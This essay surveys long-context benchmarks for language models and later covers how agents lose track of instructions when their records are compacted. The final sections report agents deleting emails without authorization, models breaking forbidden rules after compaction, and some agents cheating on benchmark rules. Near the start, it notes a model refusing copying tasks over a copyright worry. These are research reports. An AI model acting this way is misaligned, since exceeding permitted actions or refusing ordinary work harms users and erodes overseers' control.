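For a more realistic test, Chroma took 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about past chats between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not say when a gardening workshop took place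 or when the user planted tomatoes, although it gave both dates. However, the two versions differ in more than length, because in the short one a person has already found the relevant parts.

In the last experiment, models had to copy a text of 25 to 10,000 words in which all words but one were the same, such as a single "apples" among thousands of repetitions of "apple". Chroma turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum. All models became less accurate as the text grew. They placed the odd word correctly more often when it came early, and many repeated the common word past the correct length until they reached the output limit. While copying the word "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro began writing what looked like a news item about a sheriff in Orange County. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89 percent of the tasks, in one case on the grounds that the text might be copyrighted.

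These failures are weaker evidence about reading long texts than the needle experiments, because the output grows along with the input. Chroma scored each copy by edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace, relative to length. It also let replies run to twice the length of the input. A model that copied everything correctly but kept writing up to that limit could therefore lose about half its score for one mistake.

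The needle experiments are good evidence that in mid-2025 longer input alone made leading models worse at an easy task. They can't show that progress had plateaued, because Chroma compared models at only one date.

### Eight needles near a million tokens

MRCR provides scores over time, which are needed to support a claim about progress. The table shows average percentage scores on the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, which includes a correction OpenAI made in December 2025. A dash means that these sources give no score for that range.

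| Model | Available by | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 10.8 | – | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 45.4 | – | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
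| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

The first three rows come from the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6. Its Gemini scores come from Context Arena, an outside tester. The next three rows come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and the last two come from the launch pages for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series and for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic labels its longest range "1M", but it starts at 524,000 tokens, so it is practically the same as OpenAI's "512K–1M".

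In 2025, the complaint that models could not use very long inputs was accurate on this test. Near a million tokens, Sonnet 4.5 did little better than choosing poems at random. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4 percent that June, despite its million-token window. A year after Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI reported 96.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Willison thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the long-standing problems with language models, and the figures support him for this kind of retrieval.

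Progress was uneven. The best published score in the longest range was 78.3 percent in February, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 74.0 and 73.8 percent. In July, progress in this range could have looked stalled, but Astra scored higher two months later. Even during those months, scores between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens improved, with one OpenAI model scoring 81.5 percent and the next 91.5 percent.

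The apparent speed of progress also depends on the threshold for usable length. If usable length is the longest range in which a model averages at least 80 percent, it rose fourfold in about a month, from 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 to 512,000 for GPT-5.5. With a threshold of 90 percent, it was 64,000 tokens for both models. Astra exceeds both thresholds in the longest range.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little here because testers use different settings. For GPT-5.2 at up to 256,000 tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* found scores of 77.0 and 70.0 percent from OpenAI and 63.9 percent from Context Arena. Scores also depend on the number of needles. Google has often quoted 91.5 percent at 128,000 tokens, but its technical report gives Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 58.0 percent for eight needles up to that length. The survey suggests that the higher figure comes from an easier version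 of the test. Differences in settings might account for a gap of 10 or 15 points, but not for a rise from 18.5 to 96.3 percent.

Scores also differ between models. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in the same series as Sol, scored 41.3 percent in both of the longer ranges. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0 percent at 128,000 tokens and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9 percent, but both scored 26.3 percent near a million tokens, so someone who used only Google's models that winter could fairly have said that retrieval from the longest inputs was not improving.

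Companies have also concluded too much from these scores. In March, Anthropic told customers in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that they no longer needed to summarize or clear away earlier text. It cited Opus 4.6's score of 78.3 percent, though the model had lost more than a fifth of the marks. CodingFleet made the opposite mistake when it warned in the spring that no model was safe above 500,000 tokens. The warning was reasonable for the models CodingFleet had looked at, but on this test it was out of date by September.

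### Why Opus 4.7 scored so much lower

Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 within about two months. It scored 33 points lower than its predecessor in the 128K–256K range and 46 points lower near a million tokens, but did better on many other tests.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Mowshowitz attributes the drop to a change in how the model reasons. As he understands it, Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support because it sets the length of its own thinking. The missing budget can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 still scored 76.0 percent near a million tokens when Anthropic let it set its own thinking length at maximum effort, against 78.3 percent with a fixed budget of 64,000 tokens. But Opus 4.7 may think much less about questions of this sort, and Mowshowitz notes other tests on which it seemed to do worse for that reason.

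CodingFleet explains the drop more favorably, saying that Opus 4.7 declines to answer when information is missing instead of making something up. But in MRCR, the requested poem is always in the text. The drop is also too large to come only from less guessing. Guessing at random among eight poems scores about 21 percent on average if wrong poems score 0.10, so a model that stopped guessing would lose at most 21 points. To lose 46, it would also have to refuse many questions that its predecessor answered correctly.

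Anthropic's staff have said that it is phasing out MRCR. They argue that the test uses many distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs, and that Anthropic cares more about applied work such as long-context coding. Their argument explains why Anthropic would tolerate a lower score but doesn't identify what caused the drop.

Some evidence supports their view that MRCR is a poor guide to other uses. On GraphWalks, in which a model follows links through a large network, Opus 4.7 scored 76.9 percent at 256,000 tokens, up from 61.5 percent for Opus 4.6. One user, whom Mowshowitz quotes, shows each new model the same long unpublished story, in which characters lie to one another and get confused. Opus 4.7 was the first to understand it consistently. So a model can get much worse at picking out the right poem while getting better at other things people do with long texts.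 By the same reasoning, a large gain on MRCR might not carry over to those other uses.

### Practice on similar tests

As with Chatbot Arena, a developer can tune a model for MRCR without leaked answers. Software can generate any number of practice conversations with different poems and animals, and a model trained on them would do well even on a secret set of questions in the same format. Developers can train for RULER the same way. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI trained Astra like this, but companies had good reason to do so once they were all advertising eight-needle scores.

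Readers can no longer compare the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same long-context test. Anthropic is dropping MRCR in favour of GraphWalks. OpenAI published scores on both tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 77.1 percent on GraphWalks at a million tokens, against 79.4 percent for Claude Mythos 5. But OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists only MRCR under long context and has no MRCR scores for other companies' models. Each company may have good reasons for its choice of tests.

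The gain would still be useful if it came from training on similar tasks. Lawyers need to find the fourth draft of a clause rather than the fifth, and programmers need the current version of a function that appears in several files. Such training also doesn't guarantee success at great length, since Hu and colleagues' small models had been trained on similar tasks and still failed the harder one. Even if OpenAI trained Astra on tapir poems, the model can tell eight near-copies apart in inputs of more than half a million tokens. This refutes the claim that language models can't find facts reliably at such lengths, and it is hard to reconcile with the milder claim that this ability has hardly improved.

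It is unclear how far the gain extends beyond requests that name exactly what they want. In MRCR, the words "poem about tapirs" directly identify the candidates, whereas someone searching a case file may not know which words the relevant letter uses. Giving Astra NoLiMa-style questions about long, unpublished documents, with several plausible distractors for each question, would be a good test. If its accuracy stayed near 96 percent, practice on MRCR would be very unlikely to explain the gain. If accuracy fell to 50 percent, much of the improvement would be specific to MRCR's format.

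## Reasoning over the whole of a long text

A model that can find any single fact in a long text may still fail at questions that depend on many facts. An invented log from an office equipment cupboard illustrates four tasks of this kind:

1. Monday: Ana borrows the projector.
2. Tuesday: Ana gives the projector to Ben.
3. Tuesday: Ben borrows the camera.
4. Wednesday: Ben gives the projector to Carla.
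5. Thursday: The camera comes back undamaged.
6. Friday: The camera came back on Thursday with a cracked lens.

| Task | Question | Answer | Lines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | How often did one colleague give equipment to another? | Twice | All six |
| Following links | Who got the projector from the person Ana gave it to? | Carla | 2 and 4 |
| Reconciling contradictions | Was the camera damaged when it came back? | The entries disagree | 5 and 6 |
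| Noticing an absence | Did anyone return the projector? | No entry records it | All six |

In a retrieval test, the question usually describes the passage the model needs, and the model can stop once it finds that passage. These tasks are harder. The question about links names neither Ben nor Carla, so a reader has to find Ben in line 2 before knowing to look for line 4. A count is wrong if it misses a single entry. For the last question there is nothing to find, so a reader has to read the whole log to justify the answer.

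Small errors also compound when a task requires every fact to be right, as they do when a client accepts a project only if it meets every requirement. If a model picks up each fact 99 percent of the time, independently, it will get all of ten facts 90 percent of the time, all of a hundred 37 percent of the time, and all of 400 only 2 percent of the time. To get 400 invoices all right nine times in ten, it could misread only about one invoice in 3,800. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misreads one supplier's invoice may misread all of that supplier's invoices, but a model with a near-perfect retrieval score can still do poorly on long counts.

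*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) uses short texts to compare questions with the answer in one passage and questions that require two facts. As Dhara and Sheth padded the text from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5 to 57.0 percent on the one-passage questions and from 57.5 to 30.5 percent on the two-fact questions. The comparison is flawed because they kept only a 256-token extract around each answer, which may not contain the second fact. Some of the larger drop may come from padding that misled a model that already had to guess.

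### Following links in a large network

OpenAI's GraphWalks benchmark tests the second task on its own. The input is a long list of one-way links between nodes with meaningless names. In the search version, the model must list the nodes reachable at a specified depth, according to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k*. In the parents version, it must list every node that links to a given one. If the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→C, the nodes two steps from A are D and E, and the parents of C are A and F.

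The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed nodes that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct nodes that the model listed):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that answers D, E and F to the search question has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.8. An average of 80 percent could therefore mean that every list contained a mistake.

The table gives scores on the search version. Those under 128,000 tokens come from AI Stats and those at a million from CodingFleet. Both sites collect other people's results.

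| Model | Date | Under 128K | 256K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 77.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 78.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 94 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 61.5 | about 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 93 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | – | 45.4 |

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored only a point above o3 on tests of this ability, but four months later GPT-5.2 scored close to the maximum on the shorter inputs.

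Leaderboards may rank models on scores from different text lengths. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* puts Opus 4.6 second with 61.5 percent and GPT-5.5 third with 45.4 percent. Opus 4.6's score matches Anthropic's result at 256,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's is for a million. At a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. The leader, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 80.0 percent, but it is unclear at what length.

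Both models did better on the parents version at a million tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 72.0 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 58.5 percent, according to CodingFleet. This makes sense because a model can find a node's parents in one pass through the list, while a search must finish each step before starting the next.

The July 2026 scores at that length are much higher, at 77.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 79.4 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Whichever version Sol's score comes from, it is well above GPT-5.5's on both, so OpenAI's models improved a great deal in three months.

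A short program solves GraphWalks exactly. An agent that can write and run code on the list does not need to solve it by reading, so the benchmark is of little use for evaluating such an agent. Code helps less with links in ordinary prose, where one letter may refer to another only as "what we discussed in March".

### Counting, and answers that are not there

Oolong, a benchmark from November 2025, tests counting. One part consists of long lists of short texts, such as messages that may or may not be spam. The items aren't labelled, so the model has to classify each one before it can say, for example, which category is most common. The other part asks about transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, including how often certain dice rolls occurred. A numerical answer that is off by d scores 0.75^d of a mark, so an error of one scores 0.75 and an error of five scores 0.24.

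At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50 percent on both parts. These were the leading models of mid-2025, but each has had several successors since.

The largest study of such questions, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026), tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and processed 172 billion tokens. Software filled a database with invented facts and then used templates to produce documents from it, so the right answers were known in advance and no model could have seen them in training.

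Some questions needed only one document. Others required aggregation across documents, such as a count, sum or comparison. The rest were trap questions about people or details that were not in the documents, so any specific answer to them was invented.

Roig tested 26 of the models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points at the longer length. GLM 4.7 lost only 3.2 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Invented answers became more common in 19 of the 26 models. GLM 4.5, which invented the fewest, did so on 1.19 percent of the traps at 32,000 tokens and 3.19 percent at 128,000.

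Eleven models also took the test at 200,000 tokens, and all of them invented answers to more than 10 percent of the traps. GLM 4.6 did so for 7 percent at 32,000 tokens, 14 percent at 128,000 and 72 percent at 200,000. Performance can evidently decline gradually up to one length and then sharply beyond it.

As inputs grew longer, accuracy fell most on aggregation questions, which require combining documents. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B scored about 93 percent on both single-document and aggregation questions. At 200,000 tokens, it scored 81.7 percent on single-document questions and 60.7 percent on aggregation questions. Length may not be the only reason, because longer inputs contained more documents and so could require counting more items.

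Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, was the only one that did not get worse between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 24.8 to 28.6 percent, which Roig attributes to noise. Another possible explanation is that its rate of invented answers to trap questions, which the documents could not answer, fell from 47.5 to 28.3 percent. The study's averages imply that about a third of the questions at 32,000 tokens were traps. If that share stayed the same at 128,000 tokens, the fall in invented answers alone would have added about six points to the model's overall accuracy. Since accuracy rose by only 3.8 points, the model must then have done worse on the questions that did have answers. A program that replied "not in the documents" to every question would have scored higher than the model, at about 33 percent.

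### Reports and medical records

Questions about realistic documents often combine several of these tasks. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. When the benchmark came out in December 2024, the best model, o1-preview, scored 57.7 percent and human experts scored 53.7 percent. But the experts had only 15 minutes per question. At 250 words a minute, they could read fewer than 4,000 words in that time, so they had to skim or search even the shortest texts. The comparison is also two years old, and o1-preview is now obsolete.

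Artificial Analysis has a similar benchmark, AA-LCR, with more recent scores. At launch, each of its 100 questions came with a set of company reports, legal documents or other papers totalling about 100,000 tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Most of the questions concern company documents, and a typical task is to compare financial figures across several annual reports. No answer is stated outright, and the model has to infer it from several documents. Another model then judges whether the reply agrees with the official answer.

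Reading 100,000 tokens would take a person about five hours. Individual human testers got 40 to 60 percent of the questions right on the first attempt, and the best model in August 2025, o3, got 69 percent. The question writers kept only questions that three weaker models got wrong, so part of the difficulty was deliberate.

Kimi K3 now leads with 88.7 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*. With 100 questions, a score at this level has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the top models means little.

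Part of the rise from 69 to 89 percent may come from changes to the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys, added instructions for the models and changed the grader. If o3 had answered all 16 of those questions correctly but been marked wrong, its corrected score would be 85 percent. The true improvement is probably larger than the four points this extreme case implies, but the two published scores aren't enough to determine it. The faulty keys also meant that a perfect model might have scored only 84 percent on the original version. It is odd that these errors went unnoticed, because for every question at least one human tester had given the answer marked as correct.

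In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped AA-LCR from its Intelligence Index. The index still includes GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. An attempt passes only if it meets all of its task's criteria, about 13 per task, so small error rates on individual criteria compound here too.

MLCR, a medical benchmark from the company Wisedocs, uses shorter texts but is much harder. It contains ten invented patient records of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each made up of 50 to 150 summaries in which doctors may disagree and the patient's condition changes. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* gives the example of a question that asks, in part, whether the record contains a formal refusal of surgery. The record implies a refusal but doesn't document one, and a complete answer has to point that out.

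Artificial Analysis runs 60 of the hardest questions, which Wisedocs keeps private, three times each. Three models act as judges. An answer is accurate if nothing in it contradicts the record, complete if it covers every part of the question and the important gaps in the record, and passes if most judges find it both. The best results, from Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, include models released in November 2026:

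| Measure | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9% |
| Complete | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.8% |
| Pass (both at once) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.9% |

The strongest models rarely write anything false about these records, but they leave things out. Fable 5.2 is not among the top three for completeness, and third place is 61.1 percent, so at least 38.9 percent of its answers were incomplete. These incomplete answers account for more than two thirds of its failures. For an insurer that relies on the answer, an omission may be worse than an obvious mistake because nothing in the answer shows that something is missing.

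Artificial Analysis now uses different judges for MLCR, so Claude Fable 5's higher score of 64.4 percent in August doesn't show that models have got worse. The choice of judge makes a large difference. While calibrating the test, Wisedocs found that a Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on accuracy only 12.9 percent of the time. Rewriting the judges' instructions raised this to 62.3 percent.

It is also uncertain how much the length of the records contributes to the low pass rate. The longest record fills about 6 percent of a million-token window. Nobody has published results for the same questions when models are given only the relevant summaries. Those results would separate the difficulty of reading the record from that of the medical reasoning.

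### Losses at a few thousand tokens

Some recent models lose accuracy on inputs even shorter than these. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tested Jev, which picks from a list of options instead of writing an answer, and two ordinary language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. The texts were 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens long and came from two benchmarks. BABILong scatters simple statements about people and objects through unrelated prose. NoLiMa-MC is a multiple-choice form of NoLiMa, the test in which question and needle share few words. All three models became less accurate as the texts grew longer.

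On a third benchmark, the original LongBench, Jev's accuracy was 93.5 percent for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 percent for texts of around 20,000. This drop is harder to interpret because the longer texts come with different questions, which may be more difficult.

For one BABILong task, Duan and colleagues also grouped the results by the position of the sentence that supports each answer. All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle of the text, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4 percent. Liu and colleagues had found this pattern in models from 2023, and it evidently persists in some models from 2026. The task needs only one supporting sentence, so this is a failure to find a fact. A model that misses a sentence in the middle will also get wrong any count or comparison that depends on it.

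More reasoning may not fix this. Reasoning before answering raised several language models' overall scores on Duan and colleagues' benchmark by six to nine points, but it barely helped on the long-document questions, which were mostly limited to about 20,000 tokens.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and all 35 models in Roig's study are open-weight, and they may not represent the strongest models available. This applies most to Roig's results, because many of the models in that study were small and most of the others have been replaced. But a result shouldn't be dismissed just because a model is open-weight, since Kimi K3, which leads AA-LCR, is also open-weight.

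### Plateau, lag or missing measurements

Models are still getting better at following links through a long text. The best GraphWalks scores at a million tokens rose from about 40 percent in February 2026 to nearly 80 percent by July. This task is harder than retrieval, yet scores on it kept rising between April and July, while OpenAI's best score near that length on MRCR, a retrieval test, did not change.

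There is better evidence for a lag. In April 2025, o3 reached a score on inputs under 128,000 tokens that OpenAI's models did not match at a million tokens until July 2026, about fifteen months later. Roig's results also point to a lag behind retrieval, since accuracy fell faster on aggregation questions than on single-fact questions as the documents grew. This is the cleanest comparison because the same models answered both kinds of question about the same documents.

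The lag may depend on how much a model can write while reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on GraphWalks at a million tokens. It often did poorly on the state-tracking tasks in *LEAPS* at half that length, where Yen and colleagues had limited its reasoning. A model that has to record hundreds of intermediate results could reach such a limit before finishing.

For counting, contradictions and absences, nobody can yet distinguish a plateau from progress, because both AA-LCR and MLCR changed their rules during 2026.

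The newest models also lack results at the lengths where they are most likely to do badly. MLCR includes these models but tests them only up to 64,000 tokens, and AA-LCR stops at about 100,000. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved retrieval at a million tokens, but OpenAI's launch table for it has no GraphWalks score. Good results on shorter inputs don't show that a model will do well on longer ones. As *Long Context Benchmarks* points out, GPT-5.2's retrieval scores looked nearly perfect partly because its window ended at 256,000 tokens. The decline beyond that point became visible only with GPT-5.4, which had a window of a million tokens.

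## Keeping track during long working sessions

In most tests of long context, a model receives the whole text at the start. An agent starts with a short request, and most of the text in its context window comes from its own work. That text keeps growing, includes the agent's mistakes and may outgrow the window before the job is done.

### How an agent fills its window

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop refunds the wrong amounts, and tells it not to change the database. The figures below are invented.

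| What enters the window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and descriptions of the tools | 10,000 |
| The programmer's request | 100 |
| Eight source files | 80,000 |
| Output of 15 test runs | 60,000 |
| 60 commands, with the model's reasoning | 50,000 |

The request makes up 0.05 percent of this record, and the warning about the database is only part of that.

Much of the rest is out of date. When the agent edits a file it has read, the old version stays in the window alongside the change. The early test runs still list failures the agent has since fixed. If it wrongly blamed the currency conversion at step 10, it reads that conclusion again at each of the next 50 steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that repetition can make an obsolete plan look current. This resembles MRCR, where a model has to tell near-copies apart, except that nobody tells the agent which copy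 it needs.

### The same task in a larger environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how well agents perform as the amount of material around a task grows. In one task, the agent has to collect final-exam dates from a course website and a mailbox and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but software can add courses, move exam notices from the website to the mailbox, and mix in irrelevant messages. A script measures the size of the environment by fetching everything the agent would need to read and counting the tokens.

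The benchmark has 15 tasks, each in five random versions, for 75 runs at every size. A program checks the finished spreadsheet or database, and the agent passes only if all of it is right. The table gives the percentage of runs passed at five of the seven sizes.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
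| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

When a record outgrew the model's context window, the harness dropped the oldest part, which probably explains some of the decline for Claude and DeepSeek. It can hardly explain the decline for Gemini, whose window was at least four times as large as the largest environment.

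In one run, an agent had to list all products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. In another, an agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46. Above about 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls stopped rising even though the environment kept growing. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini's entire record averaged only 101,000 tokens, so it had probably not read everything it needed, a problem that a larger context window would not fix.

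The task can get harder as the environment grows, even though the instructions stay the same. A larger environment can contain more exams, and one wrong entry fails the run, so the pass rate would fall even if a longer record had no effect on the agent. LOCA-bench therefore measures how well agents do when there is more to handle, which is what users care about, but it can't isolate the effect of a long record. The models tested also date from late 2025, a year ago.

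### Losing track of earlier requests

An agent can also undo work that the user asked for earlier. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FRONTALK*, tested this with 100 conversations in which a simulated user asks for a website and then for nine rounds of additions and changes. Each request comes with a few checks, such as whether every comment has a "Like" button, and an AI agent operates the finished site to carry them out. The forgetting rate is

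F = 1 − (earlier checks passed at the end) / (earlier checks passed when first requested)

If a site passed 40 checks during the user's first nine requests, and 30 of those still pass after the tenth, the forgetting rate is 25 percent.

With written requests, the rate was 4.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4 for GPT-4o, 22.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the worst of the 20 models. Typically, two requests concerned the same part of the page. A user might ask for one button and later for another beside it, and the model would rewrite that section with only the new button.

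Wu and colleagues distinguish this forgetting from the general loss of accuracy in long texts. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 handled new requests much worse in later rounds, as one would expect if length were the problem. GPT-4o handled new requests about as well in late rounds as in early ones, but it broke a fifth of its earlier work. It did slightly worse when it received all ten requests in a single message, passing 51.4 percent of the checks instead of 56.0. For Claude, a single message raised the pass rate from 45.5 to 77.5 percent. In a smaller test on 12 of the conversations, Wu and colleagues shortened Claude's context by lowering a token limit from 30,000 to 10,000, and its pass rate rose from 42.0 to 47.8 percent. They don't report forgetting rates for this test, so length may still contribute to forgetting.

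Repeating all earlier requests in every round cut GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4 to 6.3 percent. Those requests were already in the context window, so much of the forgetting was a failure to use information the model already had. In a second remedy, an agent tried out each draft of the site, checked it against every request so far and reported the faults, and the model then rewrote the site. This cut the rate to 0.4 percent, but the rate was still 16.1 percent when the agent checked only the newest request.

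Most of these models are now old. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It describes GPT-6 Astra as better at keeping track of the original request, but its launch page includes no score for this.

### How errors and losses compound

Small errors compound over the steps of a job, as they do over the facts in a document. If an agent has a 0.99 probability of getting each step right, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 0.37. Losses from compaction accumulate in a similar way, because each summary can leave something out. If each compaction has a 0.95 probability of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail survives ten of them is about 0.60.

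Both figures are too pessimistic if the agent can check and repair its work. If it notices and corrects 90 percent of its errors, for example because a test fails, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.90. The agent can also recover details that a summary dropped if they are still in a file. If it recovers 80 percent of the dropped details, the effective survival rate per compaction rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the rate after ten compactions rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

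An error in a program often leaves evidence, such as a failing test, but a missing instruction usually doesn't. If an agent's summary omits the warning about the database, the agent has no reason to suspect there was one. Compaction should therefore damage instructions more than the work itself, and recent experiments support this.

### What happens in a compaction

The usual procedure has four steps:

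1. After each step, the harness counts the tokens in the window.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, usually 90 to 95 percent of the window, the harness asks the model to summarize the work so far.
3. It opens a fresh window with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
4. When the new window fills up, the model writes another summary, based partly on the previous one.

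The request for a summary can be quite detailed. One in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) requires the summary to include decisions, unfinished tasks, rules, unanswered requests from the user, and exact identifiers such as file paths and dates.

The model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need, however good the request. *KVMem* (2026) presents this as a short proof. A summary is shorter than the record, so two different records can have the same summary. For example, the first repair might have failed because of rounding in one session and a time zone in another, while both summaries state only that it failed. If the user later asks why, the model has the same information in both sessions, so it can't answer correctly in both. A longer summary makes such cases rarer but can't eliminate them.

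A harness also can't easily avoid the harm by timing compaction better. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) tested how well an agent's recent actions predict whether compaction will do damage. The best predictor scored 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how compaction affects long jobs. The agents had to reproduce the experiments in research papers, rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, or train small language models. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The OpenAI models compacted their records an average of 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, compared with at most about twice at the highest.

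The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. GPT-5.4 did no worse after 16 or more compactions. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold. The study covered only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed a small effect, but probably not a steady loss of essential details over two dozen compactions. The agents' progress was saved in files, which they could reread.

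### Instructions that disappear

The rules of these jobs were not in files. When rebuilding a program, the agent had to follow three rules: write an original version, do not copy the existing one, and do not use the internet. They appeared once, in the first message. Although the request for a summary explicitly asked for rules that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

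The first summary kept 69 percent of the rules and the tenth kept 36 percent. If every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first, the tenth would have kept about 3 percent. A rule that gets into one summary may be more likely to get into the next. The average also combines models that omitted rules at very different rates. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

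Benchmark scores may not reflect any of this, since an agent can finish the job without the rules. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and no user adds instructions during the task. This is one way benchmark scores can stay high while users see a problem.

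Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81 percent of the instructions. They lost 6.2 percent of those about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. A language model judged which instructions survived. Its figure for the total loss was 19 percent, while a model from another company put it at 24.5 percent.

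In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into records of about 100,000 tokens, and the shortened records kept only 17 percent of them on average. The figure is low partly because two of the methods shorten text without summarizing it and kept practically nothing, and because most of the models that wrote summaries were small. Each chat record also joined about 128 unrelated conversations, so a model could easily have taken an instruction in the first one to be out of date. The 81 percent from real sessions is a better guide to ordinary use. Even so, when Wang and colleagues tested real instructions from software projects in their original records, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

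An agent that has lost an instruction may still behave well, so Wang and colleagues also looked at what agents did. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. When the user also repeated the original instruction, it still deleted emails in 13. The missing instruction therefore accounts for perhaps 17 of the 30 cases. In the others, the summary may have caused the deletions, because it could turn a request for suggestions into a plan to delete spam.

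*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) made a tighter comparison, giving seven models the same forbidden request with and without a compaction beforehand. With the rule in view, no model broke it. After a compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 percent of cases, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. The summaries were deliberately short, and lowering their limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share that kept the rule from 88 to 23 percent.

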